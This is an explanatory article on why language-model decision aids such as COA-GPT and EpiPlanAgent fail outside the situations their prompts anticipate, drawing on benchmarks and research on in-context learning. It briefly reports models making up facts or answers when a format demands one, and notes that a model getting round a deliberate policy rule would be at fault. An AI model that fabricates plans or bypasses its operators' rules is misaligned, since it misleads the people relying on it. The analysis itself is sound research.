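# Brittleness of language-model decision aids outside the situations their prompts anticipate

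## What is a language-model decision aid, and what lies outside its script?

A language-model decision aid is software that uses a general-purpose language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, to propose or rank actions while a person makes the final decision. Researchers have built such tools for military planning and for disaster response, where staff must turn scattered reports into a plan under severe time pressure. Developers often build these tools from an existing model rather than training a new one. They give the model a long set of instructions and connect it to maps, databases or a simulator.

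These tools often do well in situations that the writers of their instructions anticipated. Critics call them brittle, meaning that their performance drops sharply, often without warning, when conditions differ slightly from what was expected. Testing this claim requires some understanding of what the instructions do inside the system and the different ways a situation can fall outside them.

### How a general model becomes a planning tool

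A language model estimates, for a given stretch of text, what is likely to come next. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. If *c* is the opening text and the answer consists of tokens *w₁, w₂, … wₙ*, the probability of the whole answer is

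P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, … wₙ₋₁).

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, first using a large body of text and then using examples of good answers. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

A developer who does not change the weights therefore steers the model mainly through *c*. The system prompt is the standing part of that text, which the developer supplies before any user input. In-context learning is the model's use of instructions and examples in its prompt. Despite the name, it does not change the weights, so nothing from the session is stored in them.

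Thom Hawkins, Erin Zaroukian and Adrienne Raglin, three US Army specialists writing for the Modern War Institute, point out that a user of such a system will not always get the same answer to the same question. They suggest detailed prompts, or prompts built into the system, to keep the response within an expected range.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) followed this method closely. The two researchers, at the US Army's research laboratory, wanted a tool that drafts courses of action, which are complete candidate plans offered to a decision maker. They used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo without further training and wrote a system prompt for it. The prompt assigns the model the role of a commander's assistant and lists the information it will receive: the objective, the terrain, and the friendly and hostile forces. The model may use two commands, one to move a unit to a point while engaging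 enemies on the way and one to engage a named target. It must give every friendly unit a command. The prompt also includes a template for the output and a few lines of doctrine that name the standard kinds of manoeuvre, attack and defence.

A scripted prompt is a system prompt that spells out roles, rules, permitted actions, output format and examples for expected situations. People write these prompts by hand and sometimes make mistakes. The worked example in the COA-GPT prompt, for instance, uses a `move_unit` command that is not on the list of permitted commands.

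A second message then supplied the case. Friendly forces had to cross a river by four bridges, each with a name and exit coordinates, and seize an objective on the far side. The model returned its plan as structured data, and other software translated it into orders in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The harness is the software around a model that feeds it context, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

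Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Even without human comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier systems that had learned the same scenario by trial and error, the best of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's mean score but lost more friendly units than the other methods. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit received one command at the start and kept it, while the other methods could issue commands throughout.

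Goecks and Waytowich also write that the tool adapts to new forces and changed terrain without retraining. It does accept new inputs, since anyone can type in a different river, and that is an advantage over a system trained on a single map. But the trial could not show whether the plans would still be good, because every run used the same mission and the same four bridges, against an enemy that held fixed positions or flew a fixed patrol. They leave other terrain to future work.

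### Brittleness and distribution shift

*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) describes brittleness as a system's failure to produce reasonable outcomes, or often any outcomes, just beyond the boundaries of its expertise. A system for planning bridges is not brittle in this sense because it cannot diagnose malaria, since that task is far outside its expertise.

*Brittle System Analysis* borrows its vocabulary from materials science and turns the idea into a ratio. Let *T* be the range of conditions that a system tolerates, *H* (hardness) its level of performance inside that range and *D* (ductility) its level of performance outside it. Brittleness is *H/D*, and the system's value to its user is

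P(x in T) × H × U(normal) + P(x not in T) × D × U(outside),

where *x* is the condition that the system meets and each *U* is the worth of performance in that region. Suppose one planner scores 90 on expected cases and 30 on others, a brittleness of 3, while a second scores 60 and 50, a brittleness of 1.2. If performance is worth the same everywhere, the brittle planner is the better buy whenever more than 40 per cent of cases are expected ones. If performance outside the range is worth three times as much, because those are the days when people die, the threshold rises to two thirds. So a brittle tool can still be worth having, depending on how often the unexpected comes and what it costs.

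The ratio must be interpreted carefully, because unexpected cases may be harder for everyone. With two of four bridges down, even a perfect plan delivers the food later. A fair test compares the tool's plan with the best plan available in the same circumstances. Comparing it with the tool's own score on an easy day would fault the tool for delays caused by the lost bridges.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tuned on and the cases it handles in use. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a program trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then used to sort cartoons. The shift can also be in how common each kind of case is. A diagnostic program may be used in a season when one illness is much more common than before, though the symptoms of each illness haven't changed.

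A shift is a change in the cases a system meets. A system is brittle if its performance suffers when the cases change, but a system can also perform well despite a large shift. The cases a prompted tool meets can differ from the large body of text on which the model trained, from the few situations the developer tried while wording the prompt, or from both.

### Three departures from the script

An invented tool illustrates the differences. A relief agency has twelve trucks at a depot, and four bridges lie between the depot and the camps it supplies. The tool's scripted prompt tells the model to act as a convoy planner. It lists each bridge's name, position, weight limit and status (open or closed), and specifies that a loaded truck weighs 18 tonnes and must not use a bridge with a lower limit. The model must produce a table that lists each truck, its bridge and its departure time, one truck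 per line, and the prompt includes two finished tables as examples. A dispatcher reads the table and decides. The prompt does not mention that trucks return for a second load after unloading, because this never mattered on two-way bridges.

Each item that can vary here, such as the number of trucks or the status of a bridge, is a scenario parameter: a quantity or condition of the situation. (Engineers also call a model's weights "parameters", which is a different thing.)

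**A bridge with a lower weight limit.** Flood damage cuts the limit on one bridge from 30 tonnes to 15. This is a *new value*, a known scenario parameter with a setting not used when the tool was built. The prompt has a place for the limit and a rule that uses it, so the planner has to compare a loaded truck's weight, 18 tonnes, with the new limit and send loaded trucks elsewhere. But in every case the developer tried, all four limits were above 18 tonnes, so the weight rule never altered a plan, and a model that ignored it would have passed those trials.

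Suppose repairs close one lane of the bridge, so that traffic can cross only one way at a time. This is a *new structure*, a kind of object, constraint or goal that the prompt does not describe. The dispatcher can type the news into the message box, but the prompt has no field or rule for it. The weight limit applies to each truck separately, so checking it takes twelve comparisons. With a single lane, trucks can also block one another. If a crossing takes ten minutes, a truck that sets out across the bridge at 9:00 blocks a returning truck at 9:05, and twelve trucks make 66 pairs that could conflict. The output table also has no line for a return journey, so a model could work out the right schedule and have nowhere to put half of it, a failure that would be the prompt's fault.

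An *anomaly* is an unannounced event or false reading that makes the current plan or picture wrong, such as a collapsed bridge that is still reported open. The status field is "open", as it was yesterday, so a plan that sends four trucks to the bridge follows correctly from it. Hawkins and his co-authors illustrate the general problem with a valid argument from a false premise: all birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly. If the model receives no other sign of the collapse, the reporting is at fault for its failure to notice. If the same input includes a driver's message that the road ends at the river, a good planner should compare the message with the status field and question the field. An anomaly tests the model only when the input contains evidence like this.

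The same physical event can fall under different headings depending on how it is reported to the tool. If someone had changed the fallen bridge's status to "closed", the planner's prompt would already have covered the situation. A message from the dispatcher that the bridge was down but that engineers could lay a temporary span by noon, for light vehicles only, would have introduced a new structure. Anyone who reports only that a tool "failed when a bridge collapsed" leaves out how the tool received that information, which is needed to explain the failure.

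### New to whom?

The three headings sort cases by their relation to the prompt, which can differ from their relation to the model's training text. For example, a case the prompt doesn't anticipate may still resemble text the model trained on.

| | Probably common in the training text | Probably rare or absent there |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered by the prompt** | A weight limit for each bridge | The agency's private colour code for cargo, which the prompt explains |
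| **Not covered by the prompt** | A bridge that carries traffic one way at a time | A local truce that opens the north bridge to one company's drivers on alternate days |

A great deal of writing on roads and scheduling deals with single-lane bridges with alternating traffic. The model may therefore produce a sensible plan for one even if whoever wrote the prompt never thought of it, because the model learned the relevant patterns in training. The agency's staff, by contrast, use the colour code every day and would think it too obvious to test, but the model has only the prompt's explanation of it. For the truce, the model has neither a script nor a stock of similar cases, so it must work out the constraint from the dispatcher's sentence alone.

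Both column headings include "probably" because outsiders can seldom inspect a commercial model's training text, so they infer what is familiar to the model from what is common in public writing. This makes many results hard to interpret. When a tool handles an unscripted event well, it may have worked out the problem, or its model may have been trained on many nearly identical cases.

Familiarity with a problem does not always help a language model. A Modern War Institute article describes a study in which models showed some early reasoning ability on a novel logic problem. On well-known puzzles, they tended to give the usual answer even when the wording had changed and that answer was no longer correct. A case can therefore be harder because it resembles something common in the training text. For example, a model asked about a one-way bridge with one unusual local rule might give the standard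 answer for one-way bridges.

### An older kind of brittleness

The complaint is older than language models. Expert systems, the most visible commercial form of artificial intelligence in the 1980s, applied explicit rules to a narrow field. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) describe one of the best known, R1, which checked customers' orders for VAX computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out how the parts should fit together. Each rule specified an action to take if a series of conditions all held. The 1980 prototype had about 750 rules. After more than 50 person-years of further work, R1 had about 3,500 rules and configured over 97 per cent of the VAX-11 orders it received.

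Roughly half of the added rules refined what the system already did, about 35 per cent dealt with new types of computer, and about 15 per cent widened the task to matters such as the layout of cables. People had to write each extension by hand. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) names this "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck" as the limit on the whole programme, because extracting expertise was slow and costly and experts often could not put into words what their judgement rested on. Bobrow and colleagues observe that such systems often did not specify the limits of their own knowledge. Mycin, a program for medical diagnosis, linked symptoms to diseases by rule and had no model of how a disease produces a symptom, so it had nothing else to reason from when its rules did not cover a case.

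John Holland, the University of Michigan computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms, wrote about this problem in a 1986 chapter titled *Escaping Brittleness*. In *Foundations of Learning Classifier Systems*, Bull and Kovacs describe his remedy, a system that writes and revises its own rules. Each rule's condition is a string that may contain wildcards, so 1#1 matches both 111 and 101. Matching rules bid for control, rules that lead to reward grow stronger, and the program recombines strong rules into new ones. Holland hoped that competition among rules would offer "a graceful way of handling perpetual novelty" (quoted in Forrest and Mitchell, 2016). According to Bull and Kovacs, later researchers had difficulty getting the performance he envisaged from the full system, and interest faded until simpler versions revived it in the 1990s.

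A language model avoids part of this problem because its training text covers a vast amount that nobody had to write down as rules, so it may cope with the single-lane bridge. But it fails differently from a rule system, which has no next step when no rule matches. Pride, a Xerox program for designing the paper path in copiers, asked the human designer for guidance when its stored advice could not repair a fault in the design. A language model can always continue, because its probabilities add up to one at every step and some token is always available. It can answer "I cannot plan this", but only when training or the prompt has made that answer likely. Hawkins and his co-authors warn that a model will make up facts to give a response that suits the context.

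Rule-based systems and language models differ here in degree. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* lists both unreasonable and missing outcomes among the failures of expert systems, and a loosely worded rule can fire in a case its author never imagined. A rule-based convoy planner given the false report of an open bridge would send trucks to the river as readily as a language model would. The two would probably behave differently with the single-lane bridge. A planner whose rules covered only two-way bridges would leave some trucks without a route, and the dispatcher would see the gaps. The language-model planner would most likely return all twelve lines in the usual format, and the dispatcher would have to check the times to find any that were wrong.

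## What does a scripted prompt decide in advance?

Goecks and Waytowich printed COA-GPT's whole prompt in the appendices to their paper, so readers can see what they decided before the model received a mission. The tool ran on a November 2023 version of GPT-4, so its scores are little evidence of how 2026 models would perform. But if a developer connected a current model to the same prompt and simulator, that model would have to plan with the same commands and template.

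### The parts of the prompt

| Part | What it settles | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The model drafts plans for a commander | Very little |
| Inputs | Mission, terrain, and a short record for each unit | How much weight to give each item |
| Commands | Advance to a point while fighting, or attack a named unit | Which of the two, and where or whom |
| Completeness rule | Every friendly unit receives one command | Nothing |
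| Output template | A name, an overview and a list of orders | The wording, and the content of each order |
| Doctrine | The names of standard manoeuvres, attacks and defences | Which of them to use, if any |

Each unit's record holds only an identification number, a type, a side and a position, with no field for fuel, ammunition or damage. Hostile units also come with exact positions, so the model always plans against an enemy whose location is known. In a real operation, some of those positions would be guesses or hours old, but the record has no field to mark them as uncertain.

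The doctrine excerpts name the forms of manoeuvre without explaining them, presumably because the model's training already covered them. The excerpts include the remark that the main offensive tasks flow readily from one into the next, but the output format gives each unit a single order for the whole battle, so no plan can have a unit attack first and pursue later.

The worked example has other faults besides the unlisted `move_unit` command. Its second sample order is for an aviation unit but uses the identification number of the infantry unit in the line above. The order also omits the target's coordinates, which the command's definition requires. The tool still produced usable plans, so either the model followed the written definitions over the faulty example, or the software accepted orders in either form.

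### Orders the format has no room for

COA-GPT's prompt has no command to wait. A model could approximate waiting by ordering a unit to advance to its current position, though nothing in the prompt suggests this. It still couldn't express "hold here until the artillery is destroyed, then cross", because no order includes a time or a condition.

The model has no field for asking a question. The terrain description gives no load limit for the bridges, and nine of the sixteen friendly units are tanks. A staff officer would want to know whether the bridges could carry them. The tool allows conversation only in a fixed order: the commander supplies the mission, the model returns a plan, and the commander comments on it.

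The template makes it hardest to report that no feasible plan exists. Its overview field must explain why the plan is feasible, meaning that it can accomplish the mission within the limits of time, space and resources. A model that found the mission hopeless would have to argue the opposite there. It could add a warning in the same field, which a human reviewer might notice, but it would still have to complete the list of orders below, and the simulator acts only on the orders. *PhantomFill*, a 2026 study with more than 4,500 model outputs, found that language models invent an answer when a form requires one.

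The same problem arises with new kinds of unit. If the friendly force included engineers who could lay a temporary bridge, the input could include their record. The completeness rule would require the model to give them an order, and it could order them to attack something or to advance while fighting, but not to lay the bridge.

The narrow format was a sensible compromise for a research prototype. Each of the two commands matches a function in the simulator, so the software can carry out a plan without anyone interpreting it. Having so few commands also makes plans easy to compare. The human expert in the trial worked with the same two commands.

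### The trial on one map

The sixteen friendly units faced seventeen hostile ones. The game's score added 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost or driven back over a bridge it had crossed. A unit that crossed, destroyed one enemy and was then lost therefore earned 10 points. This helps explain how COA-GPT's plans could lose more units than the trained systems and still score higher. A sound decision to wait would have scored zero, even if the format had allowed it.

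Goecks and Waytowich compared six variants of the tool. Three used only text, and three also received a map image. Each set had one variant with no human comments, one with a single round of comments and one with two rounds. The game is mostly deterministic, as they point out, so scores varied because the plans differed. Each variant's fifty battles, ten for each of five plans, are therefore closer to five independent observations.

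They also wrote the two human comments beforehand and used the same pair for every plan. In the first, they told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. In the second, they told it to send only the scout to one of the bridges and to move the other ground units, in two groups, towards the enemy's artillery. Scores rose and became more consistent after these comments, but the comments contain much of a plan for this particular map. The improvement shows that the model could turn tactical advice into valid orders, which is useful in a decision aid, but not that it would have found those tactics itself.

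The close result against the human expert also needs careful interpretation. The expert played fifteen times with a mouse and keyboard, could issue new orders throughout, and on average lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. The expert had the same two commands as the model, so being free to repeat them may account for part of the difference in losses. Goecks and Waytowich did not run the cleaner test of letting the model issue new orders every minute or so.

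The claim that the tool adapts to new forces and terrain is untested but may be true. It is plausible when only the values change, since a good model might plan well for another river or a force of twenty units. But the format prevents the tool from adapting to some new structures. If a ceasefire began at noon, for example, no model could use the format to write an order that expired at noon.

### Interface limits and model limits

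An interface limit is a ceiling on performance that comes from the information the model receives and the replies the harness can use. A model limit is a shortfall below that ceiling. Let *V\** be the value of the best plan for a situation, *Vᵢ* the value of the best plan that any planner could deliver through the interface, and *Vₘ* the value of the plan that the model delivers. The total shortfall then splits into two parts:

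V\* − Vₘ = (V\* − Vᵢ) + (Vᵢ − Vₘ).

A better model can reduce only the second part, while adding a command, a field or a source of data reduces the first.

Suppose that on the day the convoy planner's bridge is down to a single lane, the best schedule would deliver twenty loads by dark, twelve on the trucks' first trips and eight on second trips. The planner's table has no place for return journeys, so the best schedule that fits it delivers twelve. The model fills in the table with a clash that strands three trucks, and nine loads arrive. Of the eleven missing loads, eight are due to the table and three to the model. A perfect model would recover only those three. A table with room for return journeys would make the other eight possible, though the model might still schedule them badly.

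The boundary between limits set by the prompt and limits set by the software is less clear in practice, because a capable model may work around a narrow format, for example by putting a warning in COA-GPT's overview field. The prompt's wording can also rule out a choice that the software would accept. The rule that every friendly unit needs a command is one sentence in the prompt that a developer could easily delete. If the simulator then left units without commands standing still, the obstacle was the prompt rather than the software.

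Testers can help locate a failure by keeping the interface and substituting a stronger model, or by keeping the model and adding the missing option. If COA-GPT's plans improved once the same model had a "hold" command, the old command list had been limiting them. Counting errors cannot replace these comparisons. *DisasterBench* (2026) classifies the first fault in failed disaster-response plans, across 14 models and five planning methods that use a fixed output format. The model chose the wrong tool in 48.8 per cent of cases, gave a tool the wrong inputs in 35.8 per cent, and made structural errors in 15.4 per cent. All three categories describe mistakes within the format, so they would not capture a good plan that the format could not express.

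### Closed lists in civilian tools

The same restrictions appear in a recent planner for public health. *EpiPlanAgent* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that turns an outbreak report into a list of tasks, each with a responsible office and a deadline. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with the city's disease control centre to build it on DeepSeek-V3, a general language model.

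The tool works through a chain of short prompts. The first instructs the model to select the disease from a list of eight, including influenza, cholera and dengue fever. Software then fetches the stored response actions for that disease only. In the next steps, the model breaks the conditions that trigger those actions into separate points and checks the outbreak report against each. Finally, it selects tasks from the stored actions and returns them as structured data.

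The list of eight diseases has no entry for "none of these", so a report of an unknown fever would have to be entered as one of the eight, and the software would fetch that disease's plan. Every later step could then work perfectly and still produce a response to the wrong disease. The sample answers for the trigger conditions are "yes" and "no" but not "not yet known", which is often the true answer early in an outbreak.

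Mao and colleagues tested the tool with 25 public health and emergency staff on sixteen scenarios, two for each listed disease. After one round of revision, its plans contained 82.4 per cent of the actions on a checklist drawn from national guidelines, against 68.7 per cent for plans made by hand, and took 1.5 minutes to produce instead of 24.5. This is good evidence that the tool helps with the eight diseases. The checklist somewhat favours the tool, however, because its stored actions also came from official guidelines, so it could score highly by retrieving them accurately. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed collection limits the tool's ability to deal with new pathogens.

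The design is less rigid than COA-GPT's in one respect, because staff can report what happened after the first set of tasks and the model then produces another set. In a worked dengue case, inspectors found many mosquitoes at the patient's workplace. The model then recommended testing the captured insects and keeping people with the same exposure under medical observation for two weeks. The prompt still instructed the model to select these tasks from the stored actions.

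Customer-service prompts often let the model refuse a request, transfer the customer to a human or ask a question, options that these planners lack. In the benchmark *τ²-Bench* (2025), a model acts as a service agent for a shop, an airline or a telephone company, under standing instructions printed in the paper's appendix. Such agents change customers' accounts themselves, so they are not decision aids, but their prompts have the same parts as those of decision aids. The shop's agent has a list of permitted actions and must get the customer's agreement before changing an order. It must refuse requests that break the shop's policy and transfer the customer to a human when a request falls outside its permitted actions. An airline prompt in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists asking a question as a tool, alongside tools for booking and cancelling flights.

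Closed lists appear here too. The shop's agent may cancel an order only if the customer no longer needs it or ordered it by mistake, so it may not cancel for a customer who has found the same lamp cheaper elsewhere. The shop may well want this, since an interface limit can be a deliberate rule, and a model that found a way around such a rule would be at fault.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' records during visits to Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. Its prompt contains local context, a summary of clinical guidelines and worked examples. The model returns a reason, a suggested action and a colour: green for no concern, yellow for advice, or red for a warning that the clinician must read before continuing. The developers included examples that make the model return red when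 vital signs, such as pulse and temperature, are missing. In early tests, the tool also returned red for gaps in the patient's history too often for a busy clinic, so the developers relaxed the threshold.

They also found a fault that a better model would not have fixed. When a clinician dismissed a red warning, the click triggered another call to the model, sometimes before the clinician had finished typing. This could trap clinicians in a cycle of pop-ups until the engineers changed the trigger. The model must still assign one of the three colours to cases that the summarised guidelines don't cover.

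### When the exit exists and the model misuses it

An option to ask, refuse or hand over makes better results possible, but a model may use it badly. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark for customer-service agents, includes two such failures by a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. In one, a customer reports faulty mobile data and the model immediately transfers the call to a human without completing the required steps. In the other, it correctly determines that the airline's rules forbid some cancellations, but then transfers the customer without dealing with the remaining request. The interface allowed the right behaviour in both cases. These examples don't show how common the fault is, and a larger model might avoid it.

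*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that the reasoning models of that year made the opposite error, answering questions that cannot be answered. Adding an "unknown" option is only a partial remedy. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the prompt itself can lead a model to decline, whether or not the model could answer the question. In one of the paper's checks, a model that chose "unknown" must then pick one of the original answers with that option removed.

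The wording of an exit also matters, because "I am unsure" and "none of these is right" are different replies. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses a separate instruction for each. In the convoy planner, the dispatcher needs to make a phone call if it is unclear which bridge is open, but needs lighter trucks if no bridge can carry the current ones. A single "unknown" box would not show the dispatcher which of these is needed.

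Work on military planning has moved to the stage before anyone drafts a course of action. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, in which a staff reads the available documents and states the problem to be solved. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve incomplete and partly contradictory documents. They also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for a good brief, and another language model graded the briefs against them.

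The brief is prose of up to 3,000 words, and the prompt names twelve steps to cover. One is to list the information that the commander still needs before deciding. This step gave the models an explicit place for the kind of question that COA-GPT's format left out, but most of them used it poorly. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 31 per cent of the requirements on the commander's information needs. They met 58.1 per cent of the requirements whose answer was in a single document, but 33.4 per cent of those that called for a judgement not stated in any document. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of all items right.

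The word limit is an interface limit, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured part of how much it lowers scores. Without the limit, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.078 higher on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. Briefs that never reached the limit still met only 28 per cent of the requirements on information needs, so the limit does not explain that weakness. A developer who added a field for questions to COA-GPT's template could therefore expect a current model to leave out many useful ones. How a human staff would compare is unknown, because the planners in the study graded the models' briefs without writing any themselves.

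## Why do models do better on familiar cases than on altered ones?

Even with a suitable output format, how well a model plans for a case like the single-lane bridge depends on both the prompt and what it learned in training. One influential theory of how the two combine is that the prompt serves as evidence about which task the model faces.

### The prompt as evidence

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that a language model infers the task that the examples in a prompt share and continues accordingly. For example, when GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, receives "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it gives the highest probability to "Polish". OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to learn from examples like these. But biographies often give a nationality soon after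 a name, and a model has to recognise what kind of text it is reading to predict the next word of a biography well. On their account, the model recognises the task in a prompt in the same way.

If the possible tasks form a list, their formula is

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the tasks. The last factor is the weight that each task receives, and Bayes' rule gives its value:

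P(task | prompt) = P(prompt | task) × P(task) / P(prompt).

P(task) is the prior, which reflects how common the task was in training. P(prompt | task) measures how well the prompt fits the task. P(prompt) only scales the weights so they add up to one. The theory requires only that the model's predictions roughly match the results of these formulas, not that the model works through them step by step.

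Suppose the convoy planner's model assigns prior probabilities to three tasks. Task A, planning for ordinary two-way bridges, has a prior of 0.9. Task B, planning for a bridge that carries traffic one way at a time, has a prior of 0.0999. Task C, planning around a truce that opens a bridge to one company's drivers on alternate days, has a prior of 0.0001. Suppose also that each worked example in the prompt is five times as probable under the true task as under either of the others.

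Three examples of B multiply its weight by 5³, or 125, which raises it from 0.0999 to about 12.5. A stays at 0.9 and C at 0.0001, so B's share of the total is about 93 per cent. Three examples of C raise its weight only to 0.0125, which is about 1 per cent of the total, while A's share is about 89 per cent.

| Examples of the true task | Share of B, when B is true | Share of C, when C is true |
|---|---|---|
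| 0 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 36% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 93% | 1% |
| 6 | over 99% | 61% |

With three examples of the truce in its prompt, this model would still mostly plan for ordinary bridges, though the same three examples would have been plenty for the one-way bridge.

The fivefold figure is invented, and a plain instruction can be much stronger evidence than an example. If the dispatcher's sentence about the truce were 100,000 times as probable under C as under A or B, it alone would raise the probability of C to 91 per cent. The formula explains why a rare task needs more evidence than a common one, but it does not show how strongly a real model responds to a given sentence.

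Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the right task ends up fitting the prompt better than any wrong one as examples accumulate. After *n* examples, the fit of a wrong task relative to the right one is exp(*n* × *r*), where *r* is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. In the calculation above, *r* is −ln 5, or about −1.6. The prompt is odd as text, since a biography would hardly ever follow the word "German" with "Mahatma Gandhi". In their proof, *r* is reliably negative only if the tasks differ enough to outweigh this oddity.

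The proof also assumes that the prompted task is one the model learned in training. If C had a prior of zero, no number of examples could raise its probability. Later work, including *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), has applied the Bayesian account to large language models, but the assumption is easier to test on small models whose training tasks researchers can count.

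### Selecting a known task or solving a new one

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on number problems instead of text. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. Each example paired eight inputs with one output, which was the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the corresponding hidden number, plus random noise. After seeing up to sixteen examples, the model had to predict the output for new inputs.

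During training, the model met only a fixed collection of hidden lists. There are two ideal strategies for the problem, and they differ on lists from outside the collection. One is to compare the examples with every list in the collection and average the lists, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the three-task calculation again, with more tasks and equal priors. It works very well for lists in the collection and poorly for others. The alternative is ridge regression, which estimates the hidden list **w** directly from the examples:

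**w** = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here X holds the inputs, y holds the outputs and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression needs no collection, so it works equally well on a list that never appeared in training.

With up to about 64 lists in training, the transformers behaved like the first strategy and did badly on new lists. As the number of lists grew, they moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between roughly 16,000 and 33,000 lists (2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵). Further training on fewer lists than this tied the model more closely to those lists, while further training on more brought it closer to ridge regression, and it solved new lists almost as well as possible.

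This is evidence against the strictest version of the Bayesian account, in which a model can only select among its training tasks. The models did not keep to that strategy, even though the training objective favoured it. A commercial model has been trained on a very wide variety of tasks, so it may well be past a similar threshold for many kinds of problem. Larger networks, however, needed more lists to reach the threshold, so size alone did not produce the change.

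Every hidden list in the experiment was also a new value within one familiar structure. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) came closer to testing a new structure in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They trained transformers on mixtures of function families, such as straight lines and waves. When the examples came from one of these families, the model identified the family and predicted nearly as well as a model trained on that family alone.

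They then took a model trained on lines and waves and gave it examples from a weighted sum of the two. Its predictions were reasonable when either the line or the wave dominated but erratic when both contributed substantially, even though the model could handle each part separately. A planner that handles one-way bridges and alternate-day access separately might fail in a similar way when both rules apply to the same bridge.

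Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested waves of unusual frequency. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of a billion training examples had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model handled fairly rare frequencies but failed on extreme ones. Their networks had at most 9.5 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They also acknowledge that it is unclear what a "family" of tasks, or a combination of two families, would be in ordinary language. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, however, cites work in which transformers did generalise to families of functions absent from their training.

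Theoretical papers from 2025 mostly examine milder shifts, in which the kind of problem stays the same and its settings move. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), for instance, tests models on tasks whose average lies a chosen distance from zero. Some results are encouraging. In *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025), a transformer's error on functions of varying smoothness stayed close to its usual level after a shift. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) derives a correction for some of the error that a shift causes. The correction adjusts a number that controls how sharply the network concentrates on particular parts of its input. Developers who rent a commercial model cannot usually change that number. (The "temperature" setting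 that they can often change controls how randomly the software picks the next token.)

Small models therefore adapt well to new values if their training is varied, but less reliably to new combinations. Researchers outside the companies cannot repeat these experiments on a commercial model's training text, so they change one feature of a familiar problem and measure the effect.

### Altered text and arithmetic

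*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that, because language models learn to predict the next word of internet text, they would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. Forming an acronym is one such task, because the correct answer is always the words' initials, however odd they look together. The paper also predicted that the probability of the input would have a smaller effect. The convoy planner would therefore make more errors when the right schedule looks unusual than when the dispatcher's message does.

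In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models on altered versions of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular test set, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 sets of 100 questions that needed the same reasoning as the originals. They kept the new numbers close to the original range so that the arithmetic was no harder.

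Scores varied between question sets by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, both small models. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat this spread as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance could produce much of it. If a model had an 85 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 16 points apart.

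The direction of the change is better evidence. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was toward the high end of the scores on the altered sets. One possible explanation is that some of the original questions were in the training text. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Even with new values, the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and for Llama3-8b, a much smaller model.

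Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some problems longer. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The hardest version adds a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes and a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost to $18. Scores fell with each added clause, but these problems would be harder for anyone, so the drop is weak evidence of brittleness.

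Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8b both subtracted five and answered 185. Such remarks lowered the models' scores by up to 65 per cent, and the score of o1-preview, one of the strongest models tested, also fell significantly. A dispatcher could easily add a similar remark, such as that five of the twelve trucks are older than the rest.

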